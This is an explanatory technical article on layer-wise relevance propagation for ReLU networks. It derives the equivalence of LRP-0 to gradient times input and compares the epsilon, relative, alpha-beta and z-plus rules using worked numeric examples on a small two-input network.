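# Layer-wise relevance propagation in ReLU networks and the gamma rule

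## Relevance scores and ReLU networks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single predictions of a neural network. It starts from one of the network's outputs for one input, say the score for "rooster" on a particular photograph, and gives every input feature (here, every pixel) a share of that number. A positive share means that the feature raised the score, and a negative share means that it lowered it. The shares are usually displayed as a heatmap, a picture with the same shape as the input, often with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed the method for image classifiers because a yes-or-no answer alone gives a human expert little to check.

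*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes a competition-winning model that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright tag. This could not be seen from its accuracy, but a heatmap exposes it by showing the relevance on the tag. More recently, researchers have built such explanations into other procedures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists correcting spurious behaviour in vision models and searching for particular components inside language models, and warns that a flaw in the explanation can then become a flaw in the procedure that uses it.

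### Contributions in a linear model

The general task is called feature attribution. Given a function f and an input x with d features, an attribution method returns d numbers, one for each feature's contribution to f(x). The difficulty is in defining "contribution". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) finds no consensus on what a correct explanation is, and notes that popular methods give inconsistent answers for the same model and input. The disagreement can be large. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

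LRP decomposes the score a network actually produced into its sources, while sensitivity analysis finds the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. The decomposition marks the scooter, while sensitivity analysis marks stretches of empty street, because a motorbike-like shape painted there would raise the scooter score.

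For one class of models the decomposition is obvious. A linear model computes

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_d x_d + b

where each weight w_i is a fixed number from training and the bias b is a constant that does not depend on the input. The score is already a sum with one term per feature, so feature i gets its own term, w_i x_i. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2. Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The second has by far the larger weight, and any further dollar should go there. But of the final $115,000, the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

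There is little to dispute about this attribution. The terms add up to the score, apart from the bias. Each term depends on both the model and the input, so an absent feature (x_i = 0) gets zero relevance however large its weight. Setting x_i to zero lowers the score by exactly w_i x_i, whatever values the other features have. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five attribution methods they compared, including LRP with one of its rules, give the same attributions on a linear model.

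### What the ReLU takes away

A neural network stacks many such sums. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer below by weights, adds up the products and a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In the networks treated here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). With j for a neuron in one layer and k for a neuron in the next layer up, the computation is

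z_jk = a_j w_jk

z_k = Σ_j z_jk + b_k

a_k = ReLU(z_k)

Here a_j is the activation, or output, of neuron j, and w_jk is the weight on the connection from j to k. Their product z_jk is the contribution of j to k. The contributions to k sum to its pre-activation z_k, with the bias b_k treated as the contribution of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. In the lowest layer, the activations are the input features. The relevance R_j of neuron j is the part of the explained score that LRP assigns to it.

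A classifier's output layer has one neuron for each class. The neuron's value is the logit of that class, which can be negative because no ReLU follows. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Explanations usually start from the logit rather than the probability, because a probability depends on every class and can rise merely because the logit of another class fell. They can also start from a class other than the one the network predicted. Samek and colleagues suggest in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks that, after a wrong prediction, one can start from the correct class and look for the features that supported it.

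Without the ReLU, a stack of layers would still compute a weighted sum of the inputs, and multiplying out the weights would give each input's contribution. A neuron that computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2) shows how the ReLU changes this. For the input (2, 1), the contributions are 2 and −1, which add up to the output of 1. For the input (1, 2), the contributions are 1 and −2, which add up to −1, but the output is 0. Setting x_1 to zero now changes nothing, while setting x_2 to zero raises the output to 1. How much x_1 matters depends on x_2, and a fixed term for each feature cannot express that.

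The linear answer does not always work for a ReLU network, even with local coefficients in place of the weights. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: close to a given input, the same neurons stay above zero, and the network behaves like a linear function with particular coefficients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable case where using these coefficients fails. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond x = 1. The local coefficient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and the only input gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced. In a network like VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers and 138 million weights, such effects accumulate from layer to layer.

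### LRP as a set of constraints

Bach and colleagues passed the score down one layer at a time instead of going from output to input in a single step. Within one layer, the only nonlinearity is the ReLU at the end, and the contributions z_jk are still a sensible measure of what each neuron added. They defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than as an algorithm, so any procedure that satisfies the constraints counts as LRP.

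The constraints concern messages. The relevance of the output neuron is the score itself, f(x). Each neuron k then sends a message R_j←k to every neuron j that feeds it, so that messages travel against the direction of the original computation. Two equations govern them:

Σ_j R_j←k = R_k

R_j = Σ_k R_j←k

A neuron passes on exactly the relevance it holds (the first equation), and that relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above (the second). Bach and colleagues draw an example network with three inputs and three hidden neurons. The third input feeds only two of the hidden neurons, so its relevance is the sum of two messages. One of those two neurons receives all three inputs, so it splits its relevance three ways.

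Conservation follows in one line. Sum the first equation over all neurons k of a layer, swap the order of summation, and apply the second:

Σ_k R_k = Σ_k Σ_j R_j←k = Σ_j Σ_k R_j←k = Σ_j R_j

The total relevance is the same in every layer, so the relevances of the input features add up to f(x). However, a bias is a contribution that doesn't come from a neuron, so its share of the relevance drops out of the total unless one spreads it over the inputs. This is why *Playing the Network Backward* states conservation only up to the share absorbed by biases and by small terms added for numerical stability.

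Conservation sounds like a strong requirement, but it settles surprisingly little. Bach and colleagues show this with a counterexample. Take a linear classifier whose score is a sum of terms t_i, one per input, plus a bias, and define the relevance of input i as

R_i = f(x) · |t_i| / (|t_1| + |t_2| + … + |t_d|)

The fractions add up to 1, so the relevances add up to f(x), as conservation requires. But no fraction is negative, so every input's relevance has the same sign as the prediction. If there are two terms, +5 and −3, and no bias, the score is 2. The formula gives the first input 1.25 and the second 0.75, as though both had raised the score, when the second lowered it by 3. Bach and colleagues prefer to give each input its own term plus an equal part of the bias, which here gives 5 and −3, also adding up to 2.

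An equal split, 1 and 1, would conserve the score just as well while ignoring the model entirely. (This is less absurd than it sounds. Practitioners sometimes use an equal split in the lower part of a network, to make a heatmap coarser on purpose.)

Bach and colleagues consider a further constraint. If a neuron has positive relevance and its contributions have a positive sum, the larger of two positive contributions should receive a message at least as large as the smaller one's. The faulty formula satisfies this constraint because it distributes relevance in proportion to the size of the terms, which preserves their order. A condition on signs would exclude the formula. Bach and colleagues do ask that negative relevance mark evidence against the class, but the two equations they adopt as the definition of LRP do not enforce this.

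LRP is therefore a family of methods. Several propagation rules satisfy the constraints, so users have to choose among them on other grounds. Samek and colleagues wrote in their 2016 overview that conservation is enough to make a set of scores a decomposition, but that a good decomposition must meet further criteria. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs a justification.

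### A small network, with two outside comparisons

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to make the choice concrete. All its biases are zero, and it computes

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

h_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)

y = h_2 − h_1

y′ = h_1 + h_2

The outputs y and y′ serve as logits for two classes. For the input x = (2, 1), the contributions to h_1 are 2 and −1, so h_1 = 1. The contributions to h_2 are 2 and 1, so h_2 = 3. Then y = 3 − 1 = 2 and y′ = 1 + 3 = 4.

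An LRP explanation of y consists of six messages, two from y to the hidden neurons and two from each hidden neuron to the inputs. The constraints give three equations, one for each neuron that sends messages. Three messages remain free, and any pair of input relevances that adds up to 2 is possible, including 100 and −98.

It helps to have figures from a method other than LRP. The simplest is occlusion, which sets one feature to zero, reruns the network and records the drop in the output. The table gives the network's values for every combination of inputs.

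| Inputs kept | x | h_1 | h_2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| only x_1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| only x_2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing x_1 lowers y from 2 to 1, and removing x_2 lowers it from 2 to 0. These drops add up to 3, but removing both inputs lowers y by only 2. No pair of scores can match all three removals, because the scores would have to be 1 and 2 but add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues show more generally that the methods they studied match the effect of removing every subset of features only if the model behaves linearly.

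For nonnegative inputs, y equals x_2 + min(x_1, x_2). At (2, 1), both terms equal 1. The first depends only on x_2, but the minimum becomes 0 if either input is set to 0. Occlusion therefore attributes the minimum's full value to each input, which produces the surplus.

The Shapley value counts it once. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the joint winnings of a group of players, and in attribution the features replace the players. One adds the features in some order, starting from a baseline (here both inputs at zero), records how much each addition raises the output, and averages over all orders. If x_1 comes first, it adds 0 and x_2 then adds 2. If x_2 comes first, it adds 1 and x_1 then adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x_1 and 1.5 for x_2, which sum to 2. In effect, each input gets half of the minimum.

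These values are a useful standard for comparison, but they are not the only correct scores for a network. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x_1, x_2) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the function's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It assigns the full value to x_1, the smaller input, because x_1 alone determines the minimum along that line. They consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

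The attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product x_1 x_2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input one half, but with a baseline of (1, 0) it gives everything to x_2, the only input that changed. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model lead to very different results. They use the name Baseline Shapley for the version above, which replaces absent features with fixed baseline values. Zero is at least a natural baseline for the small network, because the network's output there is zero and so the Shapley values, like LRP relevances, sum to y.

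Occlusion and the Shapley value use only the network's inputs and outputs, and they assign no relevance scores to h_1 or h_2. They are also slow. Exact Shapley values require the output for all 2^d subsets of the features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and perturbing an image piece by piece can take hours. LRP takes roughly as long as one backward pass through the network, so a graphics processor can compute hundreds of explanations per second.

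## The basic rule and its equivalence to gradient times input

The two conservation equations leave each neuron free to divide its relevance in any way. The first choice that Bach and colleagues propose is to follow the forward pass, so that an input that supplied half of a neuron's pre-activation gets half of its relevance. This is the basic rule, or LRP-0:

R_j←k = (z_jk / z_k) R_k

Adding up the messages that arrive at neuron j gives its relevance:

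R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) R_k

An input's share thus depends on both its activation and its weight. Samek and colleagues justify this in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks. A high activation indicates that a feature, such as a rooster's comb, is present in the image, and the weight indicates whether the neuron above uses it.

A share can be negative or larger than 1. For example, if a neuron without a bias has three inputs that contribute 3, 2 and −4, then z_k = 1. If the neuron's relevance is 1, LRP-0 sends its inputs 3, 2 and −4. These add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 9. If the neuron's relevance is instead −1, the messages are −3, −2 and 4. The third input now gets positive relevance because it reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the class score.

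### The ReLU and the biases

The ReLU does not appear in the LRP-0 rule. Each neuron has a single relevance, which belongs to its output a_k, and LRP-0 divides it directly among the terms of z_k. Bach and colleagues observe that the activation function does not affect how a neuron divides a given relevance. It affects only how much relevance the neuron receives, because a_k determines what the neuron contributes to the layer above.

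For an active neuron (z_k > 0), the output equals the pre-activation, so the terms that share the relevance do add up to the output. An inactive neuron has a_k = 0. Its contribution to every neuron above is therefore zero, every message it receives is zero, and it has no relevance to pass on. In the small network at x = (1, 2), for example, h_1 has a pre-activation of −1, and the inputs get all their relevance through h_2. (If z_k is exactly zero, the rule reads 0/0, and one sets the message to zero.)

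To check conservation, sum the messages that neuron k sends:

Σ_j R_j←k = R_k (z_k − b_k) / z_k = R_k (1 − b_k / z_k)

Without a bias, the neuron passes on exactly what it holds. With one, the bias keeps the share (b_k / z_k) R_k. Adding up these shares over all active neurons, including the output neuron, gives the full account of the score:

f(x) = Σ_i R_i + Σ_k (b_k / z_k) R_k

The share of the score assigned to the biases can be large and can have either sign. The earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has one hidden neuron. At x = 0.5 that neuron outputs 0.5, and the score of 0.5 is the sum of the output bias, 1, and the neuron's contribution, −0.5, so the hidden neuron receives a relevance of −0.5. Its pre-activation is the sum of a bias of 1 and a contribution of −0.5 from x, so x receives 0.5 and the hidden bias receives −1. The two biases cancel, and the input receives the whole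 score. At x = 2 the hidden neuron is inactive, so the output bias receives the entire score of 1 and the input receives nothing.

### Proof of the equivalence

The local slope of this function gives the same unsatisfactory zero at x = 2, and the agreement is no accident. Bach and colleagues presented LRP as different from methods based on derivatives, since its rules do not require a differentiable activation function. But in 2016 two groups proved that on a ReLU network LRP-0 gives the same result as gradient times input:

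R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that the denominators of successive layers cancel. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gave a proof by induction, which is given below in this report's notation.

We can write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k c_k, and we claim that c_k is the derivative ∂f/∂a_k. This holds in the last hidden layer. The output neuron has no ReLU, so its relevance and its pre-activation both equal f(x) and cancel in the rule. Neuron k therefore receives a_k times its weight to the output, and that weight is ∂f/∂a_k.

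Now suppose that the claim holds for one layer, and apply LRP-0 to reach the layer below:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) a_k c_k

For every active neuron, a_k / z_k = 1. Inactive neurons drop out because their a_k is zero. What remains is R_j = a_j c_j, with

c_j = Σ_(k active) w_jk c_k

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, uses the chain rule:

∂f/∂a_j = Σ_k w_jk · ReLU′(z_k) · ∂f/∂a_k

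The derivative of the ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the two recursions are the same, and they start from the same values. Therefore c_j = ∂f/∂a_j in every layer. In the lowest layer, where the activations are the inputs, R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

The proof requires the bias to be in the denominator, because otherwise the denominator of an active neuron is not a_k and does not cancel with the a_k in the numerator. It also assumes that the bias keeps its share of the relevance, b_k c_k. Spreading that share over the inputs gives a different explanation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) states the equivalence only up to a scaling factor. Such a factor arises whenever the propagation starts from a number other than the logit, and it multiplies every relevance equally.

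Both groups include max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of a set of activations. The gradient and the relevance both flow entirely to that activation.

Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions. For an activation function φ, the basic rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio φ(z)/z replaces the derivative φ′(z) at each neuron. The ratio and the derivative are the same for the ReLU but can differ widely for the hyperbolic tangent. At z = 2, the hyperbolic tangent has a ratio of 0.48 and a derivative of 0.07, so LRP-0 passes almost seven times as much through the neuron as the gradient does.

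The result has made LRP easier to program, since any software that trains networks can already compute gradients. It is still useful for much larger models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) implements AttnLRP, a variant of LRP for language models, as a modified form of gradient times input and proves that the two agree.

### The small network again

At x = (2, 1), the network with output y = h_2 − h_1 has h_1 = 1, h_2 = 3 and y = 2. The output neuron sends −1 to h_1 and 3 to h_2. The messages to the inputs are then:

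| From | Relevance held | Contributions | To x_1 | To x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | −1 | 2, −1 | −2 | 1 |
| h_2 | 3 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | | 0 | 2 |

Gradient times input gives the same answer more quickly. Both hidden neurons are active near this input, so y = (x_1 + x_2) − (x_1 − x_2) = 2x_2. The gradient is (0, 2), and multiplying it by the input gives (0, 2).

The Shapley values were 0.5 and 1.5, because they split the minimum in y = x_2 + min(x_1, x_2) equally. LRP-0 and integrated gradients both assign all of it to the smaller input, and they must agree on this network because it has no biases. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive number scales every pre-activation by that number, so the same neurons stay active and the gradient is constant along the line from zero to x. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along that line, so it reduces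 to gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP-0. Ancona and colleagues proved that in such networks LRP-0 also coincides with DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their own proof.

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, so with biases or a nonzero reference it can assign relevance where the gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that this matters because an inactive ReLU can still carry information, since the input may have switched it off. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. For the sequence they plot, DeepLIFT gives high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input misses GATA. This is a single example chosen by DeepLIFT's inventors, so it is weak evidence of how often gradient times input fails this way. The same failure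 occurs for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2.

### Noise in deep networks

Heatmaps from LRP-0 on deep image classifiers tend to be noisy, with positive and negative pixels scattered throughout. Samek and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients, which the small network can illustrate. At x = (1.01, 1), both hidden neurons are active and the explanation is (0, 2). Lowering x_1 to 0.99 switches h_1 off, so y = x_1 + x_2 and the explanation becomes (0.99, 1). The output has fallen only from 2 to 1.99, but about half of the relevance has moved from x_2 to x_1. A deep network has many neurons that can switch this way.

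In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied the effect in networks with random weights. Each network had one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer, and they computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the derivative drifts like a random walk, so nearby inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, and the derivative at one input gives almost no information about the derivative at the next.

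They also proved how fast the similarity disappears. The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. Suppose that half of the neurons in each layer are active for each input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Then a fraction 1/2^L of the paths through L layers is active for one input and 1/4^L for both, so only 1/2^L of the paths active for the first input are also active for the second. Because the weights are random with mean zero, only these shared paths make the two derivatives similar, and the correlation between them is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

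The problem is much milder in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If these networks also use batch normalisation (a rescaling of the activations during training), the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down by a factor of ten.

Shattering is a plausible cause of noisy heatmaps, and it explains well why depth makes the noise worse, but this theorem doesn't predict how noisy a trained classifier's heatmap will be. The analysis applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theorem also compares one derivative at two inputs, while a heatmap shows many derivatives at one input.

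Noise in the input can also degrade LRP-0 heatmaps, even in a shallow network. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and added random noise to the images. On clean images, LRP-0 produced crisp heatmaps, partly because the black background has the value zero and so gets zero relevance. As the noise grew, the heatmaps deteriorated while the gradient stayed fairly stable, so the deterioration came from the input, the other factor in the product. The comparison was preliminary and made by eye, but shattered gradients are unlikely to explain the result in such a shallow network.

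They explain the result with a model of the data in which inputs mix a signal with distractors (variation unrelated to the task). Suppose x_1 is the signal plus a distractor and x_2 is the distractor alone. A model can recover the signal by computing x_1 − x_2. With a signal of 1 and a distractor of 5, the contributions are 6 and −5, so LRP-0 assigns x_2 a large negative relevance even though it contains no signal. This correctly describes the model, which uses x_2 to cancel the distractor. It is misleading only for someone who wants to know where in the input the signal lies.

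### Division by small pre-activations

Another explanation for the noise is the division in the rule. Bach and colleagues say a drawback of LRP-0 is that its messages can become unbounded when z_k is small. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) consider division by small values the main drawback of current LRP methods and design a new rule to avoid it.

In a ReLU network, however, LRP-0 messages do not grow without bound as z_k goes to zero, because R_k = a_k c_k shrinks with z_k instead of staying fixed as in the argument for unboundedness. The ratio R_k/z_k is the derivative c_k, so the message from k to j is z_jk c_k. In the small network at (1.01, 1), the contributions to h_1 are 1.01 and −1, so its pre-activation is 0.01. LRP-0 multiplies the relevance of h_1, which is −0.01, by 101 and −100. The resulting messages are −1.01 and 1, the same size as the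 contributions.

The derivative can also be large for other reasons. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) bounds a network's gradient by the product of the norms of its weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch a vector. This product may be very large in a deep network, and it does not depend on the pre-activations.

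Small denominators do cause trouble if the conditions of the proof change, for example if the bias is left out of the denominator, as in Nyiri and Gibaru's definition of LRP-0. If a neuron has contributions of 2 and −1.99, a bias of 1, and c_k = 1, its pre-activation and relevance are both 1.01. With the bias in the denominator, the messages are 2 and −1.99. Without it, the denominator is 0.01 and the messages are 202 and −200.99, about a hundred times too large even though the neuron is clearly active.

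The activation function can also cause an explosion. Softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, equals 0.69 at zero, so the ratio φ(z)/z is about 70 at z = 0.01 and grows without limit as z approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with softplus or sigmoid functions and concentrated the relevance on a few features. They suspect this ratio is the reason.

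To support their diagnosis, Nyiri and Gibaru trained a network of three fully connected layers on images of digits with uneven grey backgrounds. It reached 91% accuracy on held-out images, but they found that many of the pixels LRP-0 ranked highest had little to do with the digit. They also tested VGG-16 and call the results "quite disappointing". A noisy gradient would produce the same heatmaps, and so would grey backgrounds, because grey pixels, unlike black ones, don't multiply the gradient by zero. Running gradient times input on the same networks would separate the causes, since any difference from LRP-0 must come from the treatment of the bias or from rounding errors. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input gives exactly the same result as the basic rule without its numerical instability.

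The remaining complaint is that a neuron with a tiny activation sends messages as large as those of a strongly active one. At (1.01, 1), for example, h_1 barely affects the output but moves a whole unit of relevance from x_1 to x_2.

### LRP-epsilon

Bach and colleagues' remedy for small denominators is to add a positive number ε to them:

R_j←k = z_jk / (z_k + ε) · R_k

If z_k is negative, one subtracts ε instead, so the denominator always moves away from zero. In a ReLU network this is needed only at the output neuron, because hidden neurons with a negative pre-activation have no relevance.

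Substituting R_k = a_k c_k, as in the proof, shows what the rule does:

c_j = Σ_(k active) w_jk · z_k / (z_k + ε) · c_k

This is backpropagation with a softened ReLU derivative. The factor rises gradually from 0, reaches one half at z_k = ε and approaches 1 for large pre-activations, whereas the ordinary derivative jumps from 0 to 1 when the neuron switches on. Ancona and colleagues implement the rule this way, replacing the gradient of the activation function with a few lines of code. Their statement that LRP-epsilon equals gradient times input on ReLU networks is therefore exact only in the limit as ε approaches 0.

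The softened derivative removes the jump in the small network's explanation. With ε = 0.25 at the two hidden neurons, the explanation is (0.86, 0.93) at x = (1.01, 1) and (0.88, 0.89) at x = (0.99, 1), whereas LRP-0 gave (0, 2) and (0.99, 1). The stabiliser therefore helps against noise, but it does so by reducing the contribution of neurons close to their threshold rather than by preventing an explosion, which did not occur under LRP-0.

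Adding ε to the denominator makes some relevance disappear. With ε = 0.25, the neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −4 and relevance 1 divides by 1.25 instead of 1, so its messages are 2.4, 1.6 and −3.2. They add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to no input. In general, a neuron without a bias passes on the fraction z_k / (z_k + ε) of its relevance, which approaches zero as ε grows.

The larger a neuron's net input, the smaller the share of its relevance it loses. If the third contribution were 4 instead of −4, the pre-activation would be 9, and the neuron would lose less than 3% instead of 20%. The rule therefore suppresses neurons whose inputs are weak or cancel each other out. Samek and colleagues describe the resulting explanation as sparser, because the relevance of neurons with weak net contributions goes to zero. The losses also multiply with depth. If every neuron passed on 80%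 of its relevance, about 11% of the score would be left after ten layers.

The total relevance at the inputs is a poor guide to how much ε has changed the individual relevances. At x = (2, 1), with ε = 0.25 at the hidden neurons, h_1 passes on −0.8 of its −1, and h_2 passes on 2.77 of its 3. The inputs receive 0.25 and 1.72. Their sum, 1.97, is close to the score of 2 because the negative relevance lost at h_1 almost balances the positive relevance lost at h_2.

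The effect of a given ε also depends on the scale of the layer. A value of 0.25 is negligible where pre-activations are around 100, and it removes most of the relevance where they are around 0.1. Nyiri and Gibaru object to having to tune such parameters for each dataset. Their own rule, relative LRP, has none. It divides by the number of inputs M_k that neuron k has, instead of by its pre-activation:

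R_j←k = z_jk R_k / M_k

This rule avoids small denominators but doesn't conserve relevance exactly. Nyiri and Gibaru describe conservation as holding up to a factor, but that factor differs between neurons, because each neuron without a bias passes on its relevance multiplied by z_k / M_k. In the small network at (2, 1), h_1 has relevance −1 and passes on −0.5, while h_2 has relevance 3 and passes on 4.5. Each input receives 2, so the total is 4, but the score is 2. Scaling the input relevances to sum to 2 gives (1, 1), which is still far from the (0, 2) that LRP-0 gives.

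Relative LRP is similar to LRP-epsilon with a large ε. When ε is much larger than every pre-activation in a layer, z_jk / (z_k + ε) is nearly z_jk / ε. In a fully connected layer, where all neurons have the same number of inputs, this differs from relative LRP only by a constant factor. Relative LRP has no parameter to tune because it fixes ε at this extreme, where strongly active neurons count for far more than weak ones.

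In one test, Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the pixels that a method ranked highest, blacked out the rest and measured whether the network still recognised the digit. Accuracy soon passed 95% for every rule, including LRP-0, as they kept more pixels, so this test gives little reason to prefer one. However, when they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their relevance, Relative LRP reached more than 98% accuracy with only 5% of the pixels, which suggests that negative relevance also marks pixels the network needs.

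Neither ε nor M_k changes the proportions in which a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs. Contributions of 3, 2 and −4 lead to messages in the ratio 3 to 2 to −4 under all three rules, so the input with the negative contribution still gets the message that is largest in magnitude.

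## Favouring positive contributions: the alpha-beta and gamma rules

A rule that changes these proportions must weight positive and negative contributions differently. Let P_k be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron k, and N_k the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones, so that z_k = P_k − N_k. The bias is included in the sum that matches its sign. A hidden neuron is active, and can hold relevance, only if P_k is larger than N_k. The neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −4 has P_k = 5 and N_k = 4.

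LRP-0 divides by the difference between these sums, which is only 1 here, so most of the relevance it sends cancels out. The alpha-beta and gamma rules both limit how much relevance cancels.

### The alpha-beta rule

Bach and colleagues proposed LRP-alpha-beta together with LRP-epsilon, as a way to stabilise the propagation without losing relevance. Its idea is to divide each contribution by the sum of its own sign. In today's usual notation, the messages are

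R_j←k = α (z_jk / P_k) R_k  if z_jk is positive

R_j←k = −β (|z_jk| / N_k) R_k  if z_jk is negative

with β zero or greater and α − β = 1. The positive contributors together receive α R_k and the negative ones −β R_k, which adds up to R_k. With α = 2 and β = 1, and a relevance of 1, the example neuron sends 1.2, 0.8 and −1.

Positive and negative contributions don't cancel in either denominator. P_k can't be smaller than z_k, and it stays large when large contributions nearly offset each other. No single input can receive more than α times the neuron's relevance, or less than −β times. The bias receives a share like any other contribution, as it does under LRP-0.

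The original paper uses a different sign convention. Bach and colleagues add the two terms and require α + β = 1, so today's α = 2, β = 1 would be α = 2, β = −1 in their notation. In one illustration they set both parameters to one half, which today's convention excludes. With those values, the example neuron would send relevance of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to its inputs, and the input that lowered its pre-activation would receive the largest positive share.

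A less obvious drawback of a fixed β is that the negative contributors receive −β R_k in total, however small their contributions are. Suppose the contributions are 3, 2 and −0.05. LRP-0 assigns the third input about −0.01 times the neuron's relevance, in proportion to its small effect. With α = 2 and β = 1, the same input receives −1 times the neuron's relevance, about a hundred times as much, and the positive inputs together receive 2 times, which keeps the total unchanged.

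If there are no negative contributions, the second fraction becomes 0/0. The version of the rule in *Playing the Network Backward* adds a small stabiliser to each denominator, as common software does, which makes the fraction zero. Nothing then offsets the α on the positive side, so with α = 2 the neuron passes on twice its relevance. The proof of conservation in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* relies on the shares of each sign adding up to 1, which they do only if both signs occur.

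This happens in the small network at x = (2, 1), where both contributions to h_2 are positive. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output y = 2 sends 4 to h_2 and −2 to h_1. Neuron h_1 has contributions of both signs and sends −4 to x_1 and 2 to x_2, which conserves its relevance. Neuron h_2 sends 5.33 to x_1 and 2.67 to x_2, a total of 8 instead of 4. The inputs therefore receive 1.33 and 4.67, which add up to 6, three times the score. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 at neurons without negative contributions fixes this. The explanation is then (−1.33, 3.33), which adds up to 2, but the relevance of x_1 changes from positive to negative.

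### The z-plus rule and Excitation Backprop

The repair uses a special case that many people apply throughout a network. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative term disappears:

R_j←k = (z_jk / P_k) R_k  if z_jk is positive, and 0 otherwise

This is the z-plus rule. It works for one-sided neurons because every active neuron has some positive contribution. It also has no parameter to choose, which Samek and colleagues count as an advantage over LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma. The example neuron sends relevance of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to its inputs.

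These shares are never negative and add up to 1, so one can interpret them as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues did so in Excitation Backprop, which *Playing the Network Backward* notes is the same rule. Excitation Backprop describes a random walk that starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each input of a neuron with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends at an input feature or a bias. The relevance of a feature is the output score times the probability that the walk ends there.

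In the small network, the only positive contribution to y comes from h_2, so the walk always goes there first and never visits h_1. It then moves to x_1 with probability 2/3 and to x_2 with probability 1/3. Multiplying these probabilities by the score of 2 gives relevances of 1.33 and 0.67.

When β is greater than zero, some shares are negative, so an ordinary random walk no longer works. *Playing the Network Backward* covers the whole alpha-beta family by turning the walk into a two-player game. A step along a negative contribution passes the turn to the opponent, and α and β set the weights of positive and negative steps. The relevance of an input is the score times the weight that arrives there on the first player's turn minus the weight that arrives on the opponent's, with the subtraction done first. An input that reaches the output through two negative contributions therefore counts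 in favour of the output, which is correct if the input suppresses a neuron that suppresses the class.

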